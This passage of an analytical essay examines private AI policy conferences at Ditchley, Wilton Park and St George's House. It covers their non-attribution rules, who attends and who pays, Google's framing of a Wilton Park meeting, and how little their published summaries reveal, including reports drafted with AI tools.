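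The next morning, the official can warn colleagues to prepare for the new capability, the investor can reconsider which companies to back, and the rival can tell its research team that the capability is possible, which may be very useful to them. None of them has to name the speaker, so they can do all this without breaking the Ditchley Rule. The Chatham House Rule would allow the same. Even a promise to stay off the record, in the journalists' sense, would prevent only publication, so the rival could still brief its engineers.

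These rules protect speakers but do not keep what they say secret. They deliberately let anyone present repeat the substance of the discussion elsewhere, because a meeting whose ideas could not be repeated would have no effect on policy. A company that wants to keep a fact secret needs a non-disclosure agreement or employees who don't mention it at the meeting.

The rule protects the employee less than it might seem to. If only one company could plausibly have built such a model, people who hear about the capability can identify the company, and may then identify the employee from a published guest list. The house's rule also does not cancel any duty of secrecy the employee owes the company. Competition law is also a concern when rivals discuss their plans, and Chatham House notes in its code that its rule is not designed to conflict with that law.

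Guest and colleagues call the spread of technical insight "capabilities diffusion" and see three ways it could do harm. Companies might stop their staff from attending if they fear that secrets will reach rivals. The insights might speed up progress at the frontier, leaving less time to make the most advanced systems safe. They might also enable more groups to build such systems, which would make agreement on safety harder and reckless use more likely. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that wider access can also prevent a few companies or governments from holding too much power.

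They also warn against exaggerating the risk. A researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and one who thinks sharing it is dangerous will presumably not mention it at a dialogue either. Participants from rival countries may be especially careful. The meeting adds most risk when a researcher is willing to discuss an insight but has not yet published it.

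That reasoning is persuasive for technical methods but less so for a company's plans. An executive making a point about policy might mention in passing a release date or the result of an unfinished test, which would seldom appear in a paper. Conversations at Ditchley therefore probably leak more commercial news than algorithms.

Guest and colleagues propose these safeguards:

- Give participants clear guidelines against sharing technical details that could speed up work on capabilities.
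- Choose people who are likely to respect those guidelines.
- Keep discussion on the concepts behind safety and away from the details of frontier systems.
- Consider leaving out researchers who work directly on advancing the frontier, if the meeting can do without them.

Ditchley and Wilton Park could add the guidelines to their standard rules immediately, with very little effort or expense. Excluding frontier researchers would be a poor option for the conference houses, because officials attend partly to hear from people who build the systems. A technical briefing by people who have not seen the latest models would be safer but much less useful.

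### Does the promise make people franker?

The Ditchley Foundation (2023) describes its work in its annual report as orchestrating "frank conversations across divides". Wilton Park likewise presents its protocol as a way to protect privacy so that participants can air their views. The reasoning behind both, which is the first premise in the case for these meetings, has three steps:

1. People hold back when they fear that somebody will quote them.
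2. A rule against naming speakers removes the fear.
3. People therefore say more of what they think.

Chatham House intends its rule for people who feel constrained by loyalty to an employer, a party, a government or a locality. Even Albert, who dislikes the rule as a default, agrees that people who work for governments and corporations often cannot speak openly. An AI company employee who thinks the company is moving too fast has an obvious reason to keep that view out of the newspapers.

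The second step is weaker, because the person a speaker fears may be in the room. If the head of the department is present, a junior official will not criticise a policy more freely just because reporters are absent. The same goes for a researcher whose funder is a guest, or an executive whose main rival is. *Chatham House Rule*, from the American environmental think tank Resources for the Future, lists benefits that participants have found in the rule, including learning where other organisations stand and adjusting their own strategy accordingly. A speaker who knows that others are listening for this purpose has a reason to be guarded.

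Defenders can reply that hosts, who choose the guests, can avoid inviting people together with their bosses. Guests also attend in a personal capacity, which gives them some freedom to depart from the official line. And a boss may mind criticism much less when it is private, because it needs no public response. These replies address the concern about bosses fairly well but do little about rivals and funders, since the purpose of the meeting is to bring companies, governments and foundations together.

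Another objection is that the promise rests on trust. Neither Ditchley nor Wilton Park states a penalty for breaking it, and an anonymous leaker is hard to catch. One commenter on Garrabrant's post, with experience of several such events, wrote that many people ignored the rule or did not take it very seriously, and that late arrivals sometimes never heard it. The commenter also noticed that the people who talk openly about a confidential event tend to be those who care least about the rule.

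Repeated contact is the best safeguard against leaks. People who want another invitation, or who expect to deal with the same people for years, have a reason to keep quiet even without a formal penalty. The host can also stop inviting a guest whom others suspect. This should work better for regular guests than for newcomers, and better in a small field like AI policy than among strangers. Hosts can also make sure that everyone knows the rule, and Chatham House recommends reading it out in full or sending it to everyone beforehand. Resources for the Future limits the emailing of speaker lists and keeps names out of its notes.

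Even if anonymity does lead people to say more, some of what they add may not be worth hearing. A company executive can use it to admit a doubt or to make a self-serving claim that nobody will hold the company to. The other guests know who is speaking and can take that into account, but outsiders cannot. Albert adds that people with no employer to fear gain little from anonymity and lose credit for their ideas, which matters most to people who are already overlooked. Letting speakers choose to be named, as Wilton Park does, answers much of this complaint without exposing anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

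The best general evidence on privacy and frankness comes from the committee that sets American interest rates. Until 1993 most of its members did not know that the Federal Reserve kept verbatim transcripts of their meetings, which it then agreed to publish after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals once they knew. Publicity seems to inhibit people even when their boss can already hear them. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found more conformity, but it found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly and concluded that this gain probably outweighed the loss. The findings support the premise that privacy encourages candour, but suggest that it can also reduce preparation. They are only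 indirect evidence for a conference house, because committee members went from expecting no record to having a full record with names, and they had to vote on a decision together.

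## Who is invited, who pays and who sets the questions

The case for these meetings also assumes that the right people come. Frankness is worth much less if the people who build AI, those who regulate it or those it will affect are absent. The Ditchley Foundation listed the guests' names and job titles at the end of its note on its February 2023 meeting, so anyone can check who was there.

### Ditchley's guests in February 2023

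Many of the 41 guests had more than one job. Counting each person once, by the post most relevant to AI, gives these numbers:

- **AI developers and technology companies: 11.** Microsoft had two guests. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, Faculty, Graphcore, Meta, Naver and Stability AI had one each.
- **Academics and students: 10.** Four of them were still working on postgraduate degrees.
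- **Government and politics: 7.** Four were serving in government. The others were a Conservative MP, a Labour Party adviser and a former economic adviser to the prime minister.
- **Investors: 5.** Two of them, Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford, took on AI roles for the British government later that year.
- **Civil society and international bodies: 4.**
- **Press: 2.** One was an editor at The Economist and the other wrote a technology newsletter.
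- **Other business: 2.**

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Graphcore executive also held a chair at the University of Manchester, and one of the investors had co-founded the World Wide Web Foundation. Moving them would change a total by one or two but not the overall pattern. Companies and investors supplied 16 of the 41 guests, or 39 per cent. The director openly called them "a group deeply vested in generative AI".

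The foundation grouped the guests by country, with sixteen under the United Kingdom, six under the United Kingdom and the United States, five under the United States, four under Canada and one under Canada and the United Kingdom. Australia, Belgium, Japan, South Korea and South Africa have one each, and four guests have no country listed. These headings make the meeting look more international than it was. For example, the guest under South Africa was a doctoral student at Oxford, and one of the Canadians was a doctoral student at Cambridge.

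Nobody came from OpenAI, although the success of ChatGPT was what made the meeting urgent. Nobody came from a Chinese institution either. All seven people from government and politics were British, so when the guests discussed whether the European Union's draft AI Act was fit for the new models, no EU official was there to answer. One of the three working groups discussed the future of work without a trade unionist. No organisation representing consumers, children or artists took part. (An absence does not prove that Ditchley left someone out, because people decline invitations and the foundation does not publish refusals.)

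Some of these absences match gaps in the discussion. The director ended his note with questions that the conference had not addressed, the first being whether AI would help poorer countries catch up or widen inequality. He also thought the guests had said too little about security and geopolitics, including a possible split between Western and Chinese models. A conference with no Chinese guests and hardly anyone from a poorer country was badly placed to discuss these subjects, though different guests might have neglected them too. Ditchley did something about the absence of Chinese guests in October 2023, when it hosted a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists.

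The February meeting therefore included most of the leading AI developers and a good range of British officials, but almost nobody to represent the people who would live with the results.

### Two lists from Windsor

St George's House listed 34 guests and a rapporteur for its consultation on AI in October 2023. It held another, on AI and defence, on 13 and 14 October 2025, and its *AI & Defence* (2025) gives biographies of 38 participants. The table sorts all three lists the same way and leaves out the rapporteur.

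| Guests | Ditchley, February 2023 | St George's House, October 2023 | St George's House, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, technology and defence companies | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| Investors and finance | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Government, armed forces and politics | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Universities and research institutes | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Civil society, think tanks, professional and international bodies | 4 | 5 | 4 |
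| Press | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Other business | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 41 | 34 | 38 |

The 2023 consultation had a smaller share of guests from AI companies than Ditchley did, and Microsoft was the only very large company among them. It also had guests from Worcestershire County Council, the London Borough of Barnet and the Local Government Association. People who run technology for a council know things about how AI reaches the public that probably nobody at Ditchley knew. However, no guest came from Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, so the group on dangerous activities included nobody from the companies building the most capable models.

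At the 2025 meeting, on how the armed forces should use AI, at least eight guests worked for defence companies, including Anduril, BAE Systems, Saab and Thales. Only four were serving British officials or officers. One of the organisers of the house's AI series was also a non-executive director of Anduril's British company, whose general manager was a guest. Both facts are in the biographies, and there is nothing improper in inviting people one knows, but the connection shows how much a guest list can depend on the organisers' own contacts.

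Wilton Park publishes its participants' sectors only as percentages across all subjects. In the year to March 2026, 25 per cent of participants came from foreign ministries, 16 per cent from universities and research institutes, 10 per cent from business and 8 per cent from non-governmental organisations. Wilton Park had no sector recorded for another 14 per cent. Business does not seem to dominate its meetings as a whole, but the percentages don't show the business share at the AI meetings, which is probably higher.

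### How people get invited

The director manages Ditchley's work day to day. Staff find new people through research and recommendations, and often invite them first to a smaller working-group discussion. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2022-2023*, the house held more than a hundred of these discussions and other events, in addition to its nine conferences, in the year of the February meeting.

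A system of recommendations favours people whom earlier guests know. Rajay Naik, who ran an education company, was a member of the advisory Programme Committee when he attended as a guest in February 2023. Ditchley has tried to reach a wider range of people through an internship programme that takes about 50 students a year. The February list also included four postgraduates, which suggests that guests do not have to be senior.

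Guests receive no fee, but they get free board and lodging in return for their time and expertise, so time is a bigger obstacle than money. Microsoft can spare two people for a conference much more easily than a charity with three staff can spare one.

At Wilton Park, policy staff work with the partner requesting the meeting to frame the discussion and decide who should come. The FCDO wants the agency to be known for bringing "the right individuals together". In surveys, which went only to guests, respondents rated the selection of participants 4.44 out of 5.

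### How the questions narrow the discussion

A host can also leave a subject out, as St George's House did with existential risk and bias at its consultation in October 2023. The guests included Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was best known for its work on existential risk, and the omission is not evidence that they thought the subject unimportant. An organiser with one night and four working groups has to drop something, and doing so may well have left more time for misinformation and regulation.

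The Ditchley Foundation gave each of the three working groups in February 2023 a subject in its terms of reference:

- Group A took information systems, intellectual property and liability.
- Group B took the future of work.
- Group C took relations between government, the private sector and society.

None of them had loss of control as its subject. The paper mentioned unexpected capabilities and serious risks, but it also presented as plausible the argument that only "judiciously deploying" the models would reveal their benefits and dangers, a view that suits companies that want to release products. For further reading on risk, the foundation pointed guests to a long Stanford paper and to publications about their own models by DeepMind and by OpenAI, which had no one at the meeting.

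The guests did not keep to the terms of reference. The director wrote that the discussion returned "time and time again" to disruption and other risks, including that the technology might spin out of control. One idea in his note was for government-controlled laboratories to do the most dangerous research.

The host's choice of subjects does affect how far the guests get with a topic. The later, more detailed part of the note covers information systems, work, and the relationship between government and the private sector, the three subjects the host had assigned. The guests disagreed strongly about loss of control, and the discussion produced a list of questions, such as which early warning tests to use, but the note has no detailed section on the subject. A working group with two and a half hours might have answered some of these questions.

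### The two houses' finances

Catherine Wills, the daughter of Ditchley's founder, died in 2022 and left the charity property, land, art and investments worth about £75 million. The Ditchley Foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* lists an Oxfordshire farm, two Scottish estates and some racehorses among the assets. The trustees plan to sell much of the inheritance, invest the proceeds and spend less than 3 per cent of the portfolio each year.

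The table combines the Charity Commission's *Financial history The Ditchley Foundation*, Open Charities' *The Ditchley Foundation* and Wilton Park's accounts.

| | Ditchley Foundation, year to March 2025 | Wilton Park, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £6.45m, including £4.01m from legacies | £9.0m |
| Spending | £4.64m | About £9.0m before non-cash costs |
| Net assets | £102.4m | £2.0m |
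| Income from its own government | No grants or contracts recorded | £5.6m from the FCDO |
| Donations or company memberships | About £0.73m in donations, excluding legacies | £0.195m in memberships |

Before the legacy, Ditchley relied much more on donations from supporters. In the year of the February 2023 meeting they came to £1.13 million, equal to 31 per cent of its spending. By 2024/25, donations other than legacies had fallen to about 16 per cent. With less need for donations, Ditchley can afford to refuse a gift with conditions attached, which was harder when it was drawing down its investments at a rate its trustees called unsustainable.

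Ditchley's supporters include companies and people with an interest in AI. Microsoft is listed as a donor in both 2022/23 and 2023/24. The 2022/23 list also includes Nathan Benaich, an AI investor who attended the February meeting, and a fund set up by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. The Lumina Foundation, whose name is on Ditchley's November 2026 summit about AI and higher education, gave in both years. Deutsche Bank paid for Ditchley's German branch, which cost £142,000 in 2023/24. Other corporate donors included Open Text in 2022/23 and General Motors in 2023/24. The lists do not give the size of each gift, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the programme Microsoft paid for.

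Private hire brings in less money. Ditchley's trading company earned £318,000 in 2022/23, helped by six weeks of filming for the Netflix series The Diplomat, and £181,000 the year after, not counting income from the inherited farm. Its clients have included universities, the Rhodes Trust and the British government, which began booking away days there.

Wilton Park's biggest customer is its own ministry. About 62 per cent of its income in 2025/26 came from the FCDO, in several forms:

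- £1.87 million from FCDO departments that commissioned particular events.
- £1.77 million from the new FCDO Priorities Fund, to which departments and embassies apply for conferences that match the Foreign Secretary's priorities. The fund supported 27 events.
- £1.16 million from the aid budget, which the agency may spend only on work that qualifies as development assistance.
- £0.5 million in core funding.
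- £0.29 million in commercial income.

Each policy event brought in an average of £121,000. Wilton Park's managers aimed to get 35 per cent of revenue from outside government but got only 24 per cent, a shortfall they attribute to the Priorities Fund. They also treat income from the FCDO as a measure of the agency's relevance to the ministry. If any funder shapes Wilton Park's programme as a whole, it is far more likely to be the Foreign Secretary than a technology company.

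Private money may become more important. In January 2025 Wilton Park started the Global Impact Group, which had 32 members in 2025/26, among them Meta, BAE Systems, KPMG and two universities. Businesses with annual revenue of at least £12 million can apply, and members get "collaborative input into international policy dialogues" in return for an annual contribution. They choose their own agenda and can share recommendations with government policymakers, according to Wilton Park's *The Global Impact Group*. Membership income averages about £6,000 per member, a very small sum for Meta. The Wilton Park Foundation, a charity registered in May 2026, can also make grants to support conferences, according to Open Charities' *Wilton Park Foundation*.

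### Google's partnership with Wilton Park

Google and the FCDO were partners in the Wilton Park meeting on AI in Africa in December 2024 and the meeting on AI in the public services of emerging economies in May 2026. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI systems and cloud computing to governments.

Seven months before the May 2026 meeting, Google and the consultancy PwC had published a report on the same subject, which Google had commissioned. Bhatia (2025), in *AI Works for Governments*, introduced it as Google's head of government affairs. The Wilton Park page announcing the event cites this report and repeats its main argument. Several of the same ideas appear in the account that Wilton Park published in September 2026:

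- Bhatia argued that developing countries could "leapfrog" richer ones because they have fewer old computer systems to replace. The event page and the published account both use the same word and the same reasoning.
- PwC's *AI works for governments* sorts countries into four types: Explorers, Infra Ready, Governance Ready and Leaders. The account presents these types as one of the main themes that "surfaced during the event".
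- Google's AI Sprinters framework, an earlier set of proposals, has four pillars: policies that favour cloud computing, training in AI skills, modern data systems and "enabling" regulation. The account's conclusions ask governments to advance the same four, except that the regulation is now "risk-based".

The organisers told guests beforehand that Google had commissioned the report, and a meeting on a broad subject needs some common material to start from. Guests may have adopted the report's ideas because they found them useful. But when a company's framework is in the invitation and the opening remarks, its appearance in the conclusions is poor evidence that the guests arrived at it independently.

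Google was also more prominent in the programme than any other company. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had its own session, in which governments were advised to start with low-risk, high-return uses. Persons (2026), in *Conclusion*, lists a Google employee and a Wilton Park employee as collaborators on the published account.

Yet many of the recommendations in the account do not favour Google commercially. Guests wanted governments to guard against "vendor lock-in", where a customer cannot easily leave a supplier, and to insist on exit plans, clear data rights and systems that work with competitors' products. They suggested using several cloud providers and keeping open-source options, and they wanted binding rules for high-risk AI in public administration. *10 policy gold standards for AI leadership* (Huang and Shmooely, 2025), written on Google's behalf, had instead advised governments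 to see how far existing regulation already applied before writing new rules for AI.

The warnings about lock-in and the call for binding rules appear in the session summaries, well into a long document, but not in the highlights, conclusions and priority actions at the front. Those front sections do include policies that favour cloud computing, and a claim that in overstretched public services the risk of not adopting AI is comparable to the risk of adopting it. That could be true in a country with very few doctors, but the highlights offer no evidence for it. A minister who reads only the first few pages will get a view much closer to Google's own position than the guests' full discussion was.

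It is unclear what Google paid. Wilton Park's annual accounts mark partners that made no financial contribution, so "in partnership with" does not always mean that the partner paid. Google is not in the 2025/26 list because one of its meetings took place before that financial year and the other after it. Wilton Park could state the amount in one line of each published account.

### The argument that companies capture the meetings

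Critics of private policy meetings worry about capture, meaning that officials come to see a subject as the companies they deal with see it. Applied to the conference houses, the argument goes like this:

1. Companies with an interest in AI policy help to pay for the houses or for particular meetings.
2. They supply many of the guests and sometimes the framing.
3. What officials hear at the meetings changes what they believe or do.
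4. People outside have no equal chance to put their case.
5. Policy therefore moves towards the companies' interests.

Companies help to pay, but on the published figures they are minor funders of both houses. There is stronger evidence for the claim about guests and framing. Companies and investors made up about two-fifths of the guests at Ditchley in February 2023 and at St George's House in October 2025, and much of the framework at Wilton Park in May 2026 came from Google's ideas. Companies can therefore have a large say in the conversation without being major funders.

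There is much less evidence about what officials come to believe. Many of the guests at Ditchley came from AI companies and investors, yet the ideas in its note included compulsory safety disclosure, government laboratories and liability for developers, and some guests argued for a slowdown. If capture worked in a crude way, the guests should have recommended leaving AI companies alone. Large companies sometimes like rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford, so these ideas could still reflect capture. But a theory that treats both regulation and its absence as signs of capture is very hard to test.

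A more plausible worry is that everyone in the room takes the same things for granted. Some guests wanted a slowdown, but the director recorded that "no one really expected that to happen". Officials who hear this from the people building the technology may conclude that a slowdown is impossible, even though it depends partly on what those people choose to do. Trade unionists or members of the public might have been less ready to accept that assumption.

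Research on Bilderberg, an annual private conference of European and North American political and business leaders, gives this worry some support. *Bilderberg People* (2011), by Ian Richardson, Andrew Kakabadse and Nada Kakabadse, draws on interviews with people who had attended. It describes agreement as growing out of social pressure and the wish to belong, without anyone having to give orders. Interviews can show how members experience such a group, but not that they would otherwise have made different decisions. Ditchley's AI conference was also less of a club. Its guests disagreed openly about how near artificial general intelligence was and whether existing regulation could cope, and the note recorded both disagreements.

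People who aren't invited can answer public consultations, write to ministers and talk to the press, but none of this is equivalent to two days of meals with the government's chief scientific adviser. The Global Impact Group makes the inequality explicit by setting a minimum revenue for businesses. But large AI companies now meet heads of government elsewhere, so closing the conference houses would do little to reduce their access. Closing them might do more harm to a charity like the NSPCC, which was Wilton Park's partner for the April 2026 meeting on childhood and AI and has fewer other ways to spend three days with officials.

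One of the hosts' replies is that guests attend in a personal capacity and commit nobody to anything. This prevents a guest's remarks from binding their employer, but it does not remove the guest's own interests, such as the salary and shares that a Microsoft vice-president still has while at Ditchley.

Another reply is that the guest lists are mixed and the houses independent. The Ditchley Foundation says it is not bound by the interests of any government, party or company. It has had a formal donor policy since 2020 and says it takes on a partner only when the proposed discussion fits its programme, aims and values. The legacy makes these assurances more believable than they were in 2023. But a guest list with four people from civil society and international bodies among 41 is not very mixed.

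The best argument for inviting companies is that they hold the technical knowledge. In early 2023, private firms were doing nearly all the work on large models, and a meeting without them would have lacked first-hand knowledge of the technology. This justifies inviting researchers such as DeepMind's head of AI for science, but it is a weaker reason to invite people whose job is to represent a company to governments. Of the eleven company guests at Ditchley, one led AI policy at Amazon Web Services, another was Graphcore's senior vice-president for public policy and a third was Microsoft's chief privacy officer. Ditchley could have given those three places to a trade unionist, a consumer advocate and an EU official without losing much technical knowledge.

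## What the published summary notes say and leave out

Guests may not repeat who said what, and Ditchley does not record its discussions. Outsiders therefore depend on what the host chooses to publish to learn whether the companies in the room dominated the conversation or merely attended. The third premise in the case for these meetings is that this published material is enough to judge what officials heard and from what sort of person.

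### Four kinds of account

Ditchley's fullest kind of account is the Note by the Director. Its February 2023 note ends with a disclaimer that it reflects "the Director's personal impressions" and commits no participant to its content. Ditchley's *The impact of AI on work and education* (2024), on the February 2024 conference, has a nearly identical disclaimer that doesn't mention the director, so readers cannot tell whose impressions it reports.

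Wilton Park appoints a rapporteur and names them in the report. Alison Dunn wrote the report on childhood and AI, and Timothy Persons wrote the one on AI in emerging economies. Wilton Park's standard disclaimer describes such reports as the rapporteur's personal interpretation of the meeting but adds that they do not necessarily represent the rapporteur's views, since a rapporteur can interpret what other people said without agreeing with it. The disclaimer also states that the recommendations are not government policy, which Wilton Park needs to make clear because it is an agency of the Foreign Office.

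The St George's House report on its October 2023 consultation has no disclaimer and uses "we" for the whole group, as in "we ask for", "we offer" and "we warn strongly". This makes disagreement hard to see. For example, the report states flatly that human misuse of AI is a greater existential risk than a machine out of control. Existential risk was not on the agenda, and the guests included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, so it is unlikely that everyone considered the claim and agreed.

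The fourth kind is the short web summary, a single paragraph on Ditchley's website with no author and no disclaimer.

| Account | Written by | Names the guests? | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note by the Director (Ditchley) | The director | Yes, in February 2023 | Personal impressions; commits no participant |
| Rapporteur's report (Wilton Park) | A named rapporteur | No | Rapporteur's interpretation; not government policy |
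| Consultation report (St George's House) | Apparently the rapporteur, writing as "we" | Yes | None |
| Web summary (Ditchley) | Not stated | No | None |

None of the three hosts mentions asking guests to approve the text, though the Ottawa organisers sent theirs a draft. Ditchley's February 2024 summary puts the first AI summit in October 2023 instead of November. The British government's director for AI policy was among the guests and would presumably have corrected the date if shown a draft.

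### Inside the February 2023 note

The February 2023 note has about eight pages of text, followed by the guest list. It opens with an executive summary of why Ditchley held the meeting, who came and what they discussed. It then lists fifteen "Recommendations and ideas (not consensus but arising in the discussion)" and nine themes for Ditchley's future programme. A more detailed section covers the subjects of the three working groups, and the text ends with questions that the conference did not address.

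The meeting began with a technical briefing, in which speakers described large language models as grown rather than written, because nobody can follow their full complexity. For the same reason, they regarded alignment, or getting a model to do what its makers intend, as a deep problem that would not be solved easily. Models then performed like average students in most exams, and the speakers expected them to become outstanding very soon. One demonstration showed a Korean telephone service that calls elderly people to check on their welfare. It remembered earlier calls and could ask about a stomach pain mentioned last time, which many listeners found uncanny.

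The director described a group that was both excited and alarmed, and compared the temptation to go further to opening the next door in Bluebeard's castle. Guests who shared the same fear drew opposite conclusions. Some thought no one could regulate generative AI effectively yet and wanted a slowdown, though nobody expected one to happen. Others wanted to spread the technology as widely as possible, with personal open-source AI agents for every country, company and individual, which they saw as the only answer if it was already too late to contain AI.

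The guests also kept returning to how near artificial general intelligence was. Some scientists were "more sanguine" than those who thought it might be zero to three years away.

This disagreement appears under one of the fifteen headings, "Create government-controlled labs for the most edgy work on AI". The text below it is a warning that somebody might create artificial general intelligence by accident, or take a step towards it that runs out of control and damages the internet. It contains nothing about the laboratories, including who would run them, which work would have to move there, or whether a company could refuse.

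Several other headings are firmer than the text below them. "Make disclosure an obligation" introduces a question about whether a first law could require companies to disclose safety information. The item on liability contains a question about whether making developers liable would encourage them to check their models. Five of the fifteen headings are questions, including one about whether "ethical or responsible AI" is a distracting fantasy.

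The later pages contain some of the more practical ideas, such as auditing AI at three levels: the companies that provide the technology, the models and the applications. Labels and watermarks seemed inadequate for the expected surge in machine-made content. The note says bluntly that Britain could not win an AI race on its own and might do better to use its strength in AI as a bargaining chip in a multilateral effort. The guests compared possible controls with the rules for nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, and disagreed about whether the American drug regulator was a good model.

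The director's list of unaddressed questions is useful and fairly unusual. It includes climate, robots and whether to slow the development of AI, although some guests had argued for slowing it. Perhaps they made the argument and nobody took it up. The reader cannot tell how long the group discussed the idea.

### What "some argued" leaves out

The note has a small vocabulary for views without owners, and some of its phrases are more informative than others:

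- "Some argued" means that more than one guest held the view and that not everyone did.
- "There was division" tells the reader that there were two camps but not how large they were.
- "It was expected" gives no idea of how many people expected it or whether anyone objected.
- A bare statement, such as the judgement on Britain's chances in an AI race, could be the guests' view or the director's own.

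With 41 guests, "some" could mean three people or twenty. Suppose three guests expected artificial general intelligence within three years. A minister could treat this as a fringe opinion if the three were investors with money in AI, but would have to take it more seriously if they were the guests from DeepMind and Anthropic and a professor of computer science. The guest list includes people of all these kinds but doesn't link any of them to a view.

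The same goes for compulsory safety disclosure, which is a significant concession only if it came from the companies that would have to disclose.

Because the notes leave out the speakers' names, the public also cannot check whose forecasts were right, though most of the guests probably remember. The three years ended in February 2026, and anyone deciding whose forecasts to trust next would like to know which guests had expected artificial general intelligence by then and which had thought it less likely.

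Readers also cannot see what the director cut. Ditchley scheduled a little over nine hours of formal sessions in 2025, which would produce about 70,000 words at ordinary speaking speed. If the 2023 conference was similar, a note of four to five thousand words contains a small fraction of what was said, even before counting the working groups that met at the same time.

Notes seldom cover meals and breaks. In *The Ashby Workshops Report 2025* (2025), Fathom, an American nonprofit that runs a similar gathering on AI, tells guests that many of the most valuable insights will have come from dinners, corridor chats and breaks that the report does not capture. Defenders of residential meetings think this informal time is what makes them worth holding. If they are right, the public cannot learn about the most valuable part of a meeting from a note of its formal sessions.

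### What the houses have published since 2023

The table shows which documents are publicly available for the two houses' AI meetings. "None found" means that no public copy was found, though one may exist.

| Meeting | Terms of reference | Programme | Guest list | Account of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, AI and creative destruction, February 2023 | Yes | None found | 41 names | Full note and web paragraph |
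| Ditchley, democracy, January 2024 | Yes | Yes | None found | Web paragraph |
| Ditchley, work and education, February 2024 | Yes | None found | 33 names | Full summary and web paragraph |
| Ditchley, national security, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | None found | Web paragraph |
| Ditchley, AI and work, February 2026 | None found | None found | None found | None by June 2026, only the announcement |
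| Wilton Park, labour markets, with AI as one theme, March 2026 | None found | None found | None found | Web pages by theme |
| Wilton Park, childhood, April 2026 | None found | None found | None found | Full report |
| Wilton Park, emerging economies, May 2026 | Event page | None found | None found | Full report |

The table omits three meetings whose published record is unclear: Wilton Park's on Africa (December 2024) and weapons technologies (June 2025), and Ditchley's on digital sovereignty (March 2026). It also omits Ditchley's two most recent residential and day events with Lumina and its Science and Technology Group, which have short web texts. The last omission is a London discussion that the Ditchley Foundation's *AI and the Burning Platform* (2026) announced for June 2026.

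AI also comes up at conferences on other subjects, such as the labour market meeting. Wilton Park's *The Future of Work* (2026) has AI and the platform economy as one of its themes. The houses' own lists can also be incomplete. The Ditchley Foundation's (2023) list of that year's conferences omits the October dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists, who published a signed statement instead of a note.

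Outsiders can read more of the material Ditchley gave guests for its January 2024 meeting than of the discussion itself. The Ditchley Foundation's website has the terms of reference, the programme and a background paper on British AI policy. In that paper, the think tank Demos and the AI governance research organisation GovAI (2024) asked readers what Britain was doing well and what it might have overlooked. The foundation's account of the answers is one paragraph long. It includes the phrase "The summary concludes", so it probably condenses a longer text that the foundation has not made easy to find.

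The terms of reference for the 2025 conference on national security contain about sixty questions, including whether AI needs an equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and whether a ban on autonomous weapons would survive a war. The Ditchley Foundation's public summary is about 170 words long. It reports "near-unanimous agreement" that AI would be transformative and that progress had been faster than expected. Guests thought that governments understood this intellectually but had not acted on it, and that the gap between what governments said about AI and what they did was growing. They also discussed biological and chemical weapons. The only concrete recommendation was that leaders take part in realistic crisis exercises.

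These conclusions are respectable, but they answer almost none of the sixty questions. A reader cannot tell from them whether the guests favoured a treaty, opposed one, or discussed one at all. The foundation does not appear to have published a fuller note or a guest list, though it may have sent something to the guests. It had never promised a fuller note; the conference programme applies the Ditchley Rule to "any Note later produced".

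Ideas from such meetings sometimes become public in the papers for a later one. The 2025 terms of reference mention TRAIN, a proposed transatlantic network that would let allied countries share AI chips and data. The proposal came from Ditchley's meeting of officials and investors in November 2024, and outsiders know about it because the foundation used it to prepare the next conference.

Even where a full note exists, a casual visitor to the website may not see it. The Ditchley Foundation's current page on the February 2023 meeting has one paragraph, about enthusiasm, disruption and the need for expertise. It leaves out the government laboratories, the slowdown, the dispute over artificial general intelligence and all 41 names. The newer page on the February 2024 meeting also has only a paragraph, though the older page had the whole summary and a link to a PDF.

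Ditchley used to publish a full account and the guests' names, but it has published neither for its 2025 conference. Wilton Park publishes full accounts without the names.

St George's House published more about its 2023 consultation than Ditchley or Wilton Park did about their meetings. The programme names the working-group facilitators, so readers can see who led the discussions but not who said what. A separate participant list includes an executive from Socitm, an association for public-sector technology staff, who is missing from the list in the final report and probably did not attend. A list that a host draws up beforehand can therefore mislead readers about who attended, so a list of the people who came is more useful.

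### Reports written with AI tools

Persons's report on AI in emerging economies came out in September 2026 with an editor's note about how it was prepared. According to Wilton Park, AI tools helped develop the graphic for the highlights page and draft "select sections of text". Persons did all the analytical work and took full responsibility for the content.

Wilton Park deserves credit for disclosing this, but the editor's note doesn't identify the tools or the sections. The omission matters because the report's front sections were closer to Google's position than the session summaries were. Persons may have chosen that emphasis himself, or a tool may have left out the guests' reservations while condensing the text. Nothing suggests that the tools caused the difference, but readers can't check.

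Using an AI system also raises a confidentiality concern. A rapporteur who asks it to polish a finished, anonymous text discloses very little, but one who gives it raw notes of who said what may be passing them to a company, whether or not that company attended the meeting. It is unclear from the editor's note whether Persons gave the system a finished text or raw notes.

St George's House offers a better model. Its 2023 report ends with an unedited ChatGPT summary, printed with the prompt under the heading "tldr;", so anyone can compare the summary with the full report. The house seems to have meant this partly as a joke. In the report, the group on misinformation offered a cross-party manifesto on AI's risks and opportunities, which a Cambridge AI centre would suggest. The summary presented this as the group's recommendation and left out the opportunities. It also omitted Microsoft's offer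 of an election-security product and the fact that the organisers had kept existential risk off the agenda.

Any summary of about 200 words has to leave out a lot, and a current model would probably do better than ChatGPT did in October 2023. The errors are easy to find only because St George's House published the full text alongside the summary. Ditchley said in its February 2023 note that it would experiment with generative models in its own work, but it included no statement in its web paragraphs about how they were written.

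### Do the notes tell the public enough?

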